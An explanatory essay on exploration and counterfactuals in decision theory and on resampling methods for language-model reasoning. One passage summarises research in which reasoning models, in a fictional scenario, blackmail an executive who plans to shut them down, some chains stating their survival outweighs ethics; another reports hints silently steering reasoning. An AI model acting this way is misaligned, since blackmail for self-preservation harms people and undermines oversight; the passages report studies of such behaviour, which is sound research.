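An agent that always pays loses 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 per round on average, while one that always refuses loses only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A causal agent is supposed to refuse, since paying changes nothing except how much money it has. But LICDT pays, and Demski's proof is short:

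1. When a letter has arrived and LICDT explores by paying, there is no disaster, so it loses 1.
2. When a letter has arrived and LICDT explores by refusing, the disaster is happening, so it loses 2.
3. The inductor learns both facts from the exploratory rounds.
4. When LICDT isn't exploring, it takes the action with the better record, so it pays.

Across all rounds, the disaster is equally common whether the agent would pay or refuse. But LICDT compares only rounds in which a letter arrived, and the blackmailer's rule for sending letters links the disaster to the agent's response in those rounds. The independence condition therefore fails in the data the agent uses, though it held when the agent made the draw. The agent could avoid this mistake by choosing its response at random before it knew whether a letter would come, and by also counting the rounds without letters. It would then find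 an average loss of 1.01 for paying and 0.02 for refusing.

The proof depends on the blackmailer foreseeing the exploration. Demski expects both LICDT and LIEDT to refuse a blackmailer who doesn't foresee it, but does not prove this.

Demski later noticed that the details of exploration also matter. Suppose the agent explores by taking any action to which it gives a probability below ε, and disasters are much rarer than ε. If the agent usually paid, nearly every letter would come in a round when it was going to pay. It would become almost certain of paying, so the exploration rule would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and usually sends nothing. The agent therefore mostly escapes the blackmail, but only because it is so sure that it will pay.

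Garrabrant describes a related case in which even a predictor that foresees exploration doesn't help. The agent can take $5 or $10 and sees a coin that the predictor can't see. After heads, the agent also gets a large bonus if the predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 after tails. Suppose the bonus is $100. An agent that always takes the $10 averages $10, while one that takes the $5 only after tails averages (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50. But an agent that explores after tails learns only that the $10 pays $5 more than the $5. The bonus comes only after heads, when the agent can no longer affect what it would have done after tails. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player who wants to hide a good hand has to play other hands in a way that keeps opponents uncertain.

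### A bridge that collapses only under explorers

In the cases so far, the environment doesn't penalise exploration itself, except under Nozick's rule. In the problem known as Troll Bridge, it does.

*Musings on Exploration* describes a version of the troll bridge problem in which an agent can stay on its side of a river, which is worth 0.5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 1 if it gets across. A troll destroys the bridge if and only if the agent is crossing because its exploration step fired, and the agent then gets 0. If the agent starts out believing that the bridge is dangerous, it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge collapses every time. More exploration strengthens this belief, even though the agent would cross safely if it decided to.

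An agent that starts out crossing by choice may do better, depending on which records it uses. With ε at 1%, it might cross about 9,900 times by choice and 50 times by exploring in 10,000 rounds. LIEDT averages all of these crossings and values crossing at about 0.995, so it has no reason in these records to stop. LICDT averages only the 50 exploratory crossings, values crossing at 0, and stays on its side.

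*Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a worse version for agents that also reason about their own code. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it collapses is worth −10. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Let C be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose C has a proof, and the agent crosses anyway.
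2. Since the agent accepts the proof, it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It must therefore be crossing because it is exploring or because its logic is inconsistent.
3. In both cases, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. So if C has a proof, C is true. By Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof about the $10, C then has a proof.

The agent therefore never crosses by choice once it has found the proof. *Troll Bridge* states, without giving the details, that a logical-inductor agent may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop despite its record of safe crossings. Like the agent that expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it, this agent judges an action by what would have to be wrong with the agent for it to take that action.

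*Musings on Exploration* defends exploration against the simpler version. Randomised trials are one of the main ways to find out what causes what, and this troll sabotages those trials. We shouldn't necessarily expect a method to do well where someone has deliberately broken an assumption it needs. A troll could do the same to most other ways of exploring. If an agent tries an action because it expects to learn something useful, the troll can destroy the bridge whenever the expected value of that information is high. It could even defeat people by destroying the bridge whenever someone crosses it to do something unusual and see what happens.

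This is a good reply to the version where the agent only learns from experience. *Troll Bridge* largely agrees, since there is nothing wrong with avoiding a fire that has burned you every time. The reply is less convincing against the version with the proof, where an agent that has crossed safely thousands of times still reasons that it should not cross again.

### The assumption behind the trial

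For exploration to show what a deliberate action would do, the environment's response must not depend on whether the agent is exploring. If S means that the agent is exploring, the requirement for every action a is

𝔼(U | A = a and S) = 𝔼(U | A = a),

at least in the long run. Demski includes this in a definition of a "fair" decision problem. Troll Bridge breaks it, because an exploratory crossing pays 0 and a deliberate one pays 1.

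The assumption can also fail without sabotage. Suppose a casino has two slot machines. Half the players feel drawn to the left machine and half to the right, and whatever draws a player to a machine also lowers its payout. A player wins 20% of the time on the machine they feel drawn to and 40% of the time on the other. If a coin chooses the machine, each one pays out 30% of the time, so the trial shows no difference between them. But players who follow their inclination could double their win rate by choosing the other machine.

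*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this kind of problem with a "greedy casino" and proposes policies that use the agent's intended action as information. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) also studies how random trials can mislead when an agent's natural inclination is linked to the outcome. In the casino, the remedy is to record which machine each player was about to use before flipping the coin, then keep separate averages for the two groups.

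A predictor could do the same by recording the answer it was about to give before a random draw replaces it. The records would then show what happened when it gave 90% in cases where it would otherwise have given 10%. Averaging over these cases comes closer to a self-counterfactual than averaging over all cases, but it still doesn't give the result for one particular morning.

Satisfying the fairness assumption doesn't solve Newcomb's problem. In Demski's version, one-boxing pays 10P − 1 whether the agent takes one box by exploring or by choice, so the assumption holds exactly. Exploration also measures the effect of each action correctly. The agent still ends up with 0.05 instead of 8.96, because the loss comes from P, which depends on how often the agent takes one box. A single action hardly changes that frequency. Random actions reveal the effects of single actions while the policy stays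 the same, so they don't show what would follow from having a different policy. A deterministic program's policy, including its rule for exploring, is as much a fixed fact as its answer was.

### When causal and evidential reasoning agree

According to Demski, an agent that randomises properly and knows itself well enough has no reason to distinguish between causal and evidential decision theory. The argument gives both kinds of agent the same diagram of what causes what:

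1. An evidential agent asks what it should expect if it learns that it has taken action a. A causal agent removes the arrows leading into the action, and then asks what follows from a. Their answers can differ only if the action is evidence about its own causes.
2. Each agent settles on a probability for every action, all of them above zero, and knows these probabilities while it compares the actions.
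3. Nothing except these probabilities directly influences which action the random draw selects.
4. An agent that already knows the probabilities therefore learns nothing more about the action's causes from the action itself, so the two calculations give the same result.

Neal illustrates the effect of this self-knowledge with a version of Newcomb's problem in which half the people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but can't foresee the random draws, so it predicts one box for the first group and two for the second, and is right 80% of the time. To an outsider, someone's choice is good evidence about what the opaque box contains. But if you know that you have settled on 0.8, you can work out that the opaque box is full, and your final choice gives you no further evidence about it. An evidential reasoner in your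 position would then take both boxes, as a causal one would.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. An agent with a logical inductor gains self-knowledge fairly easily, because the inductor learns how often the agent takes each action. But the third step requires that nothing else in the world influences both the random draw and the outcome, which is much the same assumption that randomised trials rely on. Demski allows other things to match the draw only if the diagram shows them as effects of the action. If a predictor foresees the draw, its prediction then counts as an effect of the agent's choice, even though it filled the box beforehand, so a causal agent also takes one box.

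This rule produces the agreement partly through its definition of a cause. The rule does fit what an agent would find by experimenting, because a box that is full whenever the agent randomly takes only that box looks exactly like something the agent controls. Demski later became less confident in the argument because the diagrams can't represent XOR blackmail. In that problem, most people would say that paying doesn't prevent the disaster, but an agent that experiments only after receiving letters would conclude that it does.

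Even where the argument works, both theories recommend two-boxing against a predictor that can't foresee the draw, and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Demski concludes that better counterfactuals about actions won't solve these problems, and looks for other methods, including a different kind of exploration.

### Exploring whole policies

If the problem is that nobody can predict exploratory actions, an obvious fix is to make them predictable, as Demski suggests in *Predictable Exploration*. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would then fill the box whenever the agent was going to explore by taking one box, and the agent would learn that it earns more by one-boxing when the predictor can foresee it.

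One familiar difficulty is that an agent that foresees its own exploration can still believe nonsense about the other actions. Another arises in games. If your opponent in the prisoner's dilemma can see that you are about to cooperate, they can defect and take the benefit. You would learn that predictable cooperation leads to bad outcomes, so you would defect.

Demski's answer to the problem with games is to explore over policies instead of actions. One such policy is called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the other player will. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and, as before, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2. An opponent that cooperates with probability p then gets

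2(p + 0.01) − p = p + 0.02,

as long as p + 0.01 is no more than 1. The opponent therefore does better by cooperating more. If the agent occasionally follows NicerBot and the opponent can see this in advance, both do well in those rounds, and the agent has a reason to follow NicerBot the rest of the time.

This depends on the opponent. LIEDT and LICDT would defect against NicerBot because they treat its estimate of them as fixed, so defecting raises their payoff by 1. A more sophisticated opponent might also refuse to cooperate until the agent tried an even more generous policy, in effect training the agent by choosing which experiments to reward.

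Demski suggests making the decision in two stages to deal with the agent's ability to predict its own exploration. An inductor that has run for a short time chooses the policy, sometimes by exploring. A second inductor, run for much longer, supplies the beliefs the policy uses to pick an action. The early inductor can't predict the exploration, so its beliefs about the alternatives stay sensible, while other agents that have run for longer can predict it and respond. But the early inductor has to be good enough to choose a policy, and Demski has no precise account of when it is. There are also far too many possible policies to test, so someone has to pick a small set of beliefs for the policies to depend on.

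Agents in Oesterheld's theory of bounded rationality also test more than single actions, because each hypothesis they test recommends an action for every decision. Testing hypotheses this way allows two such agents to settle on cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle on any other outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee for itself, including mutual defection.

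An agent that already knows how its predictor works can skip the experiments. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that calculates the expected reward of each policy in a range and follows the best one. They tested it on a Newcomb problem with $10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects one-boxing, and $1 in the transparent box. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. However, they had given it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing left to learn. It is in the same position as a forecaster that already knows how readers will react to every number it could publish.

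Without that knowledge, someone has to try out different policies for long enough that others notice and respond. The car manufacturer could randomly assign a driving style to each of 20 cities and keep it for a year, so that local drivers get used to it. This would measure the drivers' response, which the daily coin flips missed, but it would give only 20 independent results a year.

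## Does sampling from a language model show what it would have said?

A language model normally picks its words at random, so its answers vary without an added exploration step. Running the same prompt many times shows how often each answer occurs and what text usually follows it, but not what the model would have written in a particular run if one word had been different. That also depends on how the software uses its random numbers.

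### How the model picks a token

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. For each new token, a neural network processes the prompt and the text so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampler then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end.

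The temperature, τ, controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature τ is proportional to p^(1/τ). For three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, this gives:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
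| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

The network computes the same probabilities every time it processes the same text, apart from small rounding differences, and only the sampler's draw varies. The probabilities are therefore a fixed property of the program, like the exploring agents' policies.

Suppose the newspaper's forecaster is a language model that answers 10% in 80 runs out of 100 and 90% in the other 20. Positivity holds for both answers. The researcher can also rerun the model from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with banks or patients. All the runs share the same prompt and earlier text, so any difference in what the model writes next comes from the random draws.

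However, this only works for text. Readers react only to the answer the newspaper prints, so the other 99 runs don't show how they would have responded to a different answer.

### Rerunning a chain of reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers rerun these chains from different points to find out which parts affect the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, for a total of 20 solutions averaging 144 sentences each.

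To test a sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They set aside replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time without a sentence and 90% of the time with it, the divergence is about 0.51.

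Sentences in which the model planned, or doubted and rechecked its earlier work, had more effect than sentences in which it recalled facts or calculated. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

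When researchers remove an idea from one place in a chain of thought, it can reappear a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. It studied a fictional scenario in which a model working for a company reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. From each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

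Some chains contained statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival mattered more than ethics. These usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcomes by a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Planning sentences had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues describe the self-preservation finding as a null result. It concerns only the written sentences, and a model could have a tendency to protect itself that doesn't depend on stating it.

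They also compared ways of supplying an alternative sentence. In the blackmail scenario, between 24% and 28% of sentences that people had written, or had copied from other chains of thought, had no effect on the text that immediately followed, compared with 11% of sentences that the model generated at that point. The model's sentences also changed the rate of blackmail much more.

For text, an action taken at random mostly has the same consequences as one taken by decision, because the network reads only the tokens and has no record of where they came from. An identical sentence should have the same effect whether the model sampled it or a person typed it. The difference Macar and colleagues found presumably comes from the wording, since the handwritten sentences often didn't fit the reasoning around them and the model ignored or overrode them.

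Resampling also distinguishes sentences that cause a decision from sentences that only reflect it. In another experiment, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect on the decision, which the earlier text had already determined.

The same method can trace an influence that the text never mentions. Macar and colleagues found 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the first part into a prompt that had no hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual.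 The hint seems to have influenced many small choices in the chain. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

### A necessary step can show no effect

Reading a chain of thought is much cheaper than rerunning it, so it would be useful if the text showed which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on 180 maths questions, with ten answers to each from three sizes of the Qwen3 model. They measured a step's importance by its "advantage":

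advantage = (chance of reaching the original answer just after the step) − (chance just before it).

Each chance was estimated from 50 continuations. In one solution, two steps suggested in very similar words that there might be an error somewhere. The first changed nothing, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

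A chance estimated from fifty continuations has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of up to about 10 points. This is as large as the smallest effect Du and colleagues wanted to find, so they looked for lasting shifts across many steps. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it had moved the chance by more than 10 points. Only about 2% of steps in the smallest model's answers qualified.

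Language models that read the text were poor at finding these steps. On questions from the main benchmarks, the best model scored one-ninth of the limit set by measurement noise. Models trained for the task reached about half of a cautious estimate of that limit on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% of it on correct solutions.

Du and colleagues also point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. Suppose a model must work out whether a long expression made of "and", "or" and "not" is true, and one step evaluates a part in brackets. If the model got that part wrong, the final answer might be wrong too. But when a capable model starts again from just before the step, it nearly always evaluates the part correctly, perhaps in different words. Its chance of success is therefore close to 100% both before and after the step, and the advantage is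 close to zero.

They don't consider this a flaw, because advantage measures how much a step changed the expected result, not whether the answer logically depends on it. This seems right, but an advantage of zero doesn't show what would have happened if the model had got the step wrong, because the reruns hardly ever contain that mistake. Someone could insert the mistake by hand, though the model might then notice and correct it.

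*Thought Anchors* also leaves open how to treat conclusions that a model could reach by several routes. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), deleting single steps or replacing them with filler revealed little about which steps mattered. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a model can often recover the answer from the remaining steps.

Other steps come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*) found that the answer typically becomes stable at some point in the reasoning, often within a single step, and later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with hardly any loss of performance.

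### What usually follows, and what would have followed this time

All these studies use new random numbers for each continuation, so they measure what usually follows a piece of text, whereas a self-counterfactual is about what would have happened on one particular occasion.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To find out what it would have added after "purple", someone might change the word and let the model continue. The model might then thank the user for asking, but it might also have done that after "blue" if it had been run again. The comparison mixes the effect of the new word with the effect of new random numbers. The rerun has to use the random numbers from the original run to isolate the effect of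 the word.

Causality researchers call the first kind of question interventional and the second counterfactual. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that averaging the single-case answers over all the values the noise could have taken should give the interventional result, and prove that their method does this. But many different sets of single-case answers have the same average. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, note that two causal models can give the same results for every intervention but different answers about what would have happened in a given case.

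### Three samplers with the same probabilities

To get a single-case answer, someone has to specify exactly how the sampler turns probabilities and noise into a token. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues independently chose the same rule, called Gumbel-max. The sampler draws a separate noise value g for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total:

token = argmax (ln p + g), where g = −ln(−ln u) and u is a random number between 0 and 1.

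This works like a race in which each token finishes after a time of w/p, where w = −ln u is a random waiting time. Since ln p + g equals −ln(w/p), the token with the highest total finishes first. More likely tokens tend to finish sooner, and each token's chance of winning is exactly p.

The sampler can reuse the same noise after someone changes the text. Chatzi and colleagues recreate the noise by saving the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory. Restarting with the original seed isn't enough, because a rerun that begins partway through the text would use the first random numbers for later tokens.

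Suppose the next token has probabilities of 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C, and the sampler picks B. If an earlier word had been different, the probabilities would have been 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Would the sampler still have picked B?

**Replayed Gumbel noise** always selects B again. The change in probabilities adds ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29, to B's total, adds 0.22 to C's, and subtracts 0.36 from A's. B already had the highest total and gains the most, so it is still selected.

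**A replayed single uniform draw** keeps B with probability 5/6. This sampler lays the tokens end to end in the order A, B, C and picks the one in which a random number between 0 and 1 falls. B originally covered the stretch from 0.50 to 0.80, so the number must lie there. B now covers 0.35 to 0.75. The sampler picks B again if the number is below 0.75, which has a probability of 0.25/0.30, and otherwise picks C. (Anyone who saved the number would know which. The 5/6 is for someone who knows only that the sampler picked B.)

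**A fresh draw** gives B with probability 0.40, whatever the sampler picked before. This would be right if the software computed its random numbers from the text, because changing a word would then change all the numbers.

The same calculation for each possible original token gives the chance of B after the change:

| Original token | Replayed Gumbel noise | Replayed uniform draw | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
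| A (50% of cases) | 19.2% | 30% | 40% |
| B (30% of cases) | 100% | 83.3% | 40% |
| C (20% of cases) | 2.0% | 0% | 40% |
| Average over all cases | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three samplers pick B 30% of the time before the change and 40% of the time after it. They have identical probabilities for every token and every text, so no amount of ordinary sampling can show which produced an answer.

People can inspect the sampler's code to find out what the model would have said. But the result may depend on details that seem irrelevant. If the uniform sampler listed B first or last instead of in the middle, it would be certain to keep B, even though a token's place in the list has nothing to do with its meaning.

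Chatzi and colleagues prefer the Gumbel rule because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means it switches from the original token to another only if the other token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. The uniform sampler lacks this property. In the example, it sometimes switches from B to C, even though B's probability grows by a third and C's by only a quarter.

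Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge later criticism that stability doesn't suit every application. If a system used Gumbel noise and someone recorded it, replaying it shows what that system would have produced with the same noise, though not whether the noise could have been different. If the system used another sampler, or nobody knows which one it used, the answer depends partly on the modeller's choice.

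### Experiments with replayed noise

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They collected answers to 2,000 questions and made two versions of each answer, changing one token at a different place in each version and regenerating the text after it. Across these 4,000 texts, replaying the original noise gave continuations closer to the originals than fresh noise did. In another test on the Llama model, replaying a single uniform draw also kept the text closer than fresh noise did, though not as close as replaying Gumbel noise.

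One of their examples is a short story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a magical island and loses everything. When they renamed her Maeve and used fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. When they replayed the original noise, the next part matched the original word for word, but Maeve then wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. Removing the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words. Since the replayed version of Maeve's story used the same random numbers as Lyra's, its ending must differ because the new name changed the network's probabilities.

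In a test for bias, the Llama model generated fictional census records, including 114 people with an income. Chatzi and colleagues changed each person's sex and reran the model with the same random noise. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. This pattern was not visible in the original records, where men and women had the same median income.

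Fresh draws could also measure the average effect of changing a person's sex, but they would need more samples. In the three-token example, the change raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.4. With fresh draws, the difference in whether B appears between paired runs has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.45. With replayed Gumbel noise, the change never removes B and adds it in 10% of pairs, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. Replaying the noise therefore requires only a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. This advantage doesn't depend on whether Gumbel noise gives the correct single-case answer, because the average effect is the same either way.

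Ravfogel and colleagues developed an algorithm for cases where nobody saved the noise used to generate a text. Given the text and the model's probabilities, it draws random noise values from among those that would have produced that text. Because many sets of values would have done so, the result is a range of possible counterfactuals, each with a probability.

They used this to check whether edits to a model have side effects. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older model, place the Louvre in Rome. They let the original model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, recovered the noise, and replayed it in the edited model. These sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre, so ideally the text would have stayed the same. For this edit and a similar one about koalas, between 10% and 15% of the text changed, and the other kinds of edit they tried changed more. In 75 sentences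 that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model moved it to Rome in only 54.6% of them, and it often changed unrelated details too.

Replaying noise for each token has another weakness, because the same token can mean different things in different situations. Pona and colleagues describe a game in which a player meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is what the player would have done on meeting a lion, where option 2 means facing the animal. Replaying the noise makes option 2 more likely because the player picked it before, even though hiding from the bear suggests caution. Pona and colleagues' method first classifies each action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous, and then works out the counterfactual from that, so the answer depends on which categories someone chose.

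The most practical use so far is in teaching. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for showing students an improved version of their own work that still resembles the original. The system recovers noise that would have made a language model write the student's text, then replays it while instructing the model to write for a higher score. On student summaries, adding the replay to a model already trained for the task raised similarity to the original from 0.32 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while agreement with the intended score fell from 0.69 to 0.67. On longer essays, similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.48, but agreement fell from 0.61 to 0.40.

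Four experienced teachers compared the system's rewrites of summaries with those of a model simply instructed to make minimal changes. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the system's version closer to the original 62% of the time. They didn't find its versions significantly more useful overall.

McNichols and colleagues don't claim to show what the student would have written. They call the Gumbel rule a modelling choice. Students plan and revise rather than sampling one token at a time. The system also multiplies the noise by 0.1 or 0.05 before replaying it, which has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the temperature to that value. The scaled replay is useful for controlling similarity, but its output is no longer what the same sampler would have written with the same noise.

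### Exact replay needs more than the same noise

Two runs can differ even with the same text and the same random numbers, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on which other requests they are processing at the same time. This can change the probabilities a little, which can change the token chosen when two are almost tied.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this matters. At points where a model gave two tokens nearly equal probability, the experiment compared how often each token led to a correct answer to a maths question. Most researchers restart the model by giving it the earlier text again. Matteson instead resumed from the saved internal state of the original run, repeated this with the same seeds, and then restarted from the text for comparison.

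The two supposedly identical reruns disagreed in 9% to 23% of cases about whether the chosen token had helped, hurt or made no difference. These figures leave out cases where every rerun found no difference. Giving the model the text again added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Most of the disagreements were between some effect and none, and the errors didn't clearly lean in either direction, so averages over many tokens should be largely reliable, but single cases are not. In a smaller test, using software that always does its arithmetic in the same order removed every disagreement.

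### Answers that sampling never reaches

Sampling can show only what follows answers the sampler can pick. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely ones, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.75, the sampler in the example would keep A and B, rescale their probabilities to 62.5% and 37.5%, and never pick C. Positivity then fails for C, and running the model more times doesn't change that. Both *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* used a threshold of 0.95, so their results describe models that never pick the least likely tokens.

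Truncation also weakens the replay method. Chatzi and colleagues note that their sampler is not guaranteed to be stable when it excludes tokens, though its texts still stayed closer to the originals than texts made with fresh noise did.

At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token. If the newspaper ran its forecaster this way, it would get 10% every time, so it couldn't learn from repeated runs what the model writes after forecasting 90%.

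A possible answer may still be too rare to observe. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time. Raising the temperature makes rare answers more common. With only two options, moving from temperature 1 to temperature 2 raises a probability of 0.1% to about 3.1%. But it also changes the probability of every other token, including those that come after the rare answer, so the researcher sees what a more erratic policy would write instead of what the policy in use would write.

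A better way is to insert the rare answer and let the model continue at its normal temperature. The network gives probabilities for what follows any text, so the continuation is defined even when the answer had no chance of occurring and conditional probability would give 0/0. The continuation may still be misleading if the answer looks out of place. If the model has just given several reasons to expect a calm day at the bank and "90%" is then inserted, it may go on to correct the number as if it were a typing error.

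## Must the random event ever actually happen?

A researcher can type "90%" into a language model's text even if the model would never have written it. A forecaster or agent acting in the real world can't be tested this way, and each real test has a downside, such as a patient going without a score or an agent taking a worse action. We would avoid these downsides if the alternative only had to be possible and never had to occur.

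### A threat the agent never carries out

The best case for mere possibility is the chicken rule, which tells an agent to take any action that it can prove it will not take. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that uses it. The agent has its own code, the code of its world, and an idealised device that always knows whether a statement has a proof. It works as follows:

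1. If there is a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff for which there is a proof of "if I take this action, I get this payoff".
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

In the 5-and-10 problem, this agent can't be misled by a spurious proof that the $10 pays nothing:

1. The world's code pays out whichever note the agent takes. So there is a proof that taking the $10 pays $10, and it uses no facts about the agent.
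2. Suppose there is also a proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so there is a proof that it doesn't.
3. The chicken rule then makes the agent take the $10. (If there is also a proof that it won't take the $5, it may take that instead, but then that proof is the false one.)
4. Either way, the logic has proved something false. A sound logic proves only true statements, so if the agent's logic is sound, the spurious proof doesn't exist.

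The agent finds the correct payoffs and takes the $10, and step 1 of its program never fires. It works out what taking the $5 would pay entirely from the world's code, without ever taking it. The chicken rule adds no information about payoffs, and only stops the agent's predictability from corrupting its reasoning about them.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The paper also proves that the rule is hard to avoid. An agent without the rule might test possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and keep the first one that has a proof. If there were a proof that the agent never takes the $10, every payoff for the $10 would have a proof, and the agent would keep whichever it tested first. If it tests 5 first for the $5 and 0 first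 for the $10, it ends up taking the $5.

To be sure of the best result in every world of this kind, the agent has to test the highest possible payoff first for every action. This is another form of the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would then make that action look as good as any action could be.

The rule has weaknesses even for an agent that knows its world's code. In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant points out that the rule assumes the agent finds every consequence of what it has proved. A more limited agent might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5", and then build a spurious argument on that without triggering the rule.

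The chicken rule can also make the agent misjudge the alternative that the rule keeps open. Suppose the $10 pays nothing if there is a proof that the agent won't take it, and pays in full otherwise. No such proof exists, so the agent could take the $10 and be paid. But the agent reasons that it would take the $10 only if the chicken rule fired, which would require such a proof. It therefore expects nothing from the $10 and takes the $5.

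### Why a learner needs the event itself

In the same discussion, a commenter suggested solving the 5-and-10 problem by always giving each action at least a tiny probability. Garrabrant replied that an agent that really acts on this probability is exploring, and that uncertainty without exploration would be worse because it would be unjustified.

In a logical inductor, unjustified uncertainty doesn't last. If the price of a share in "the agent takes the $10" stays at 1 cent but the agent never takes the $10, a trader can sell one share a day, collect a dollar every 100 days and never pay anything out. The definition of a logical inductor rules out such profits, so the price has to fall towards zero. Holding the price up by hand wouldn't help, because the false bet from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* loses money only on days when the agent takes the $10.

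The threat alone is enough for Slepnev's agent because it has the world's code and can prove something that contradicts any false claim about taking the $10. A learner has only records, and if it has never taken the $10, no record contradicts such a claim.

Another difference is that a logic can leave a statement undecided forever, proving neither that the agent will take the $10 nor that it won't, while a market has to give the statement a price. The exploring agent described earlier in effect applies the chicken rule to prices, since it takes any action whose probability falls below ε. It has to actually take such actions again and again, because otherwise their prices would drop below ε.

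Commenters on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* disagree about whether exploration is a hack. One objects that nearly all methods for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts depend on it. The reply is that those methods sensibly explore to gain information for later rounds, whereas exploring in a one-off decision just to give the what-if question a meaning is a hack. This distinction seems useful because collecting data requires the random event to happen, while defining the alternative doesn't if someone finds another way to define it.

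Garrabrant also describes a compromise in which an agent almost certainly never explores. It learns by simulating what would have happened if its random draw had come out the other way. This works only if the simulation is accurate and the environment does not react to what the agent does in those other possible worlds.

### Exploration that fades away

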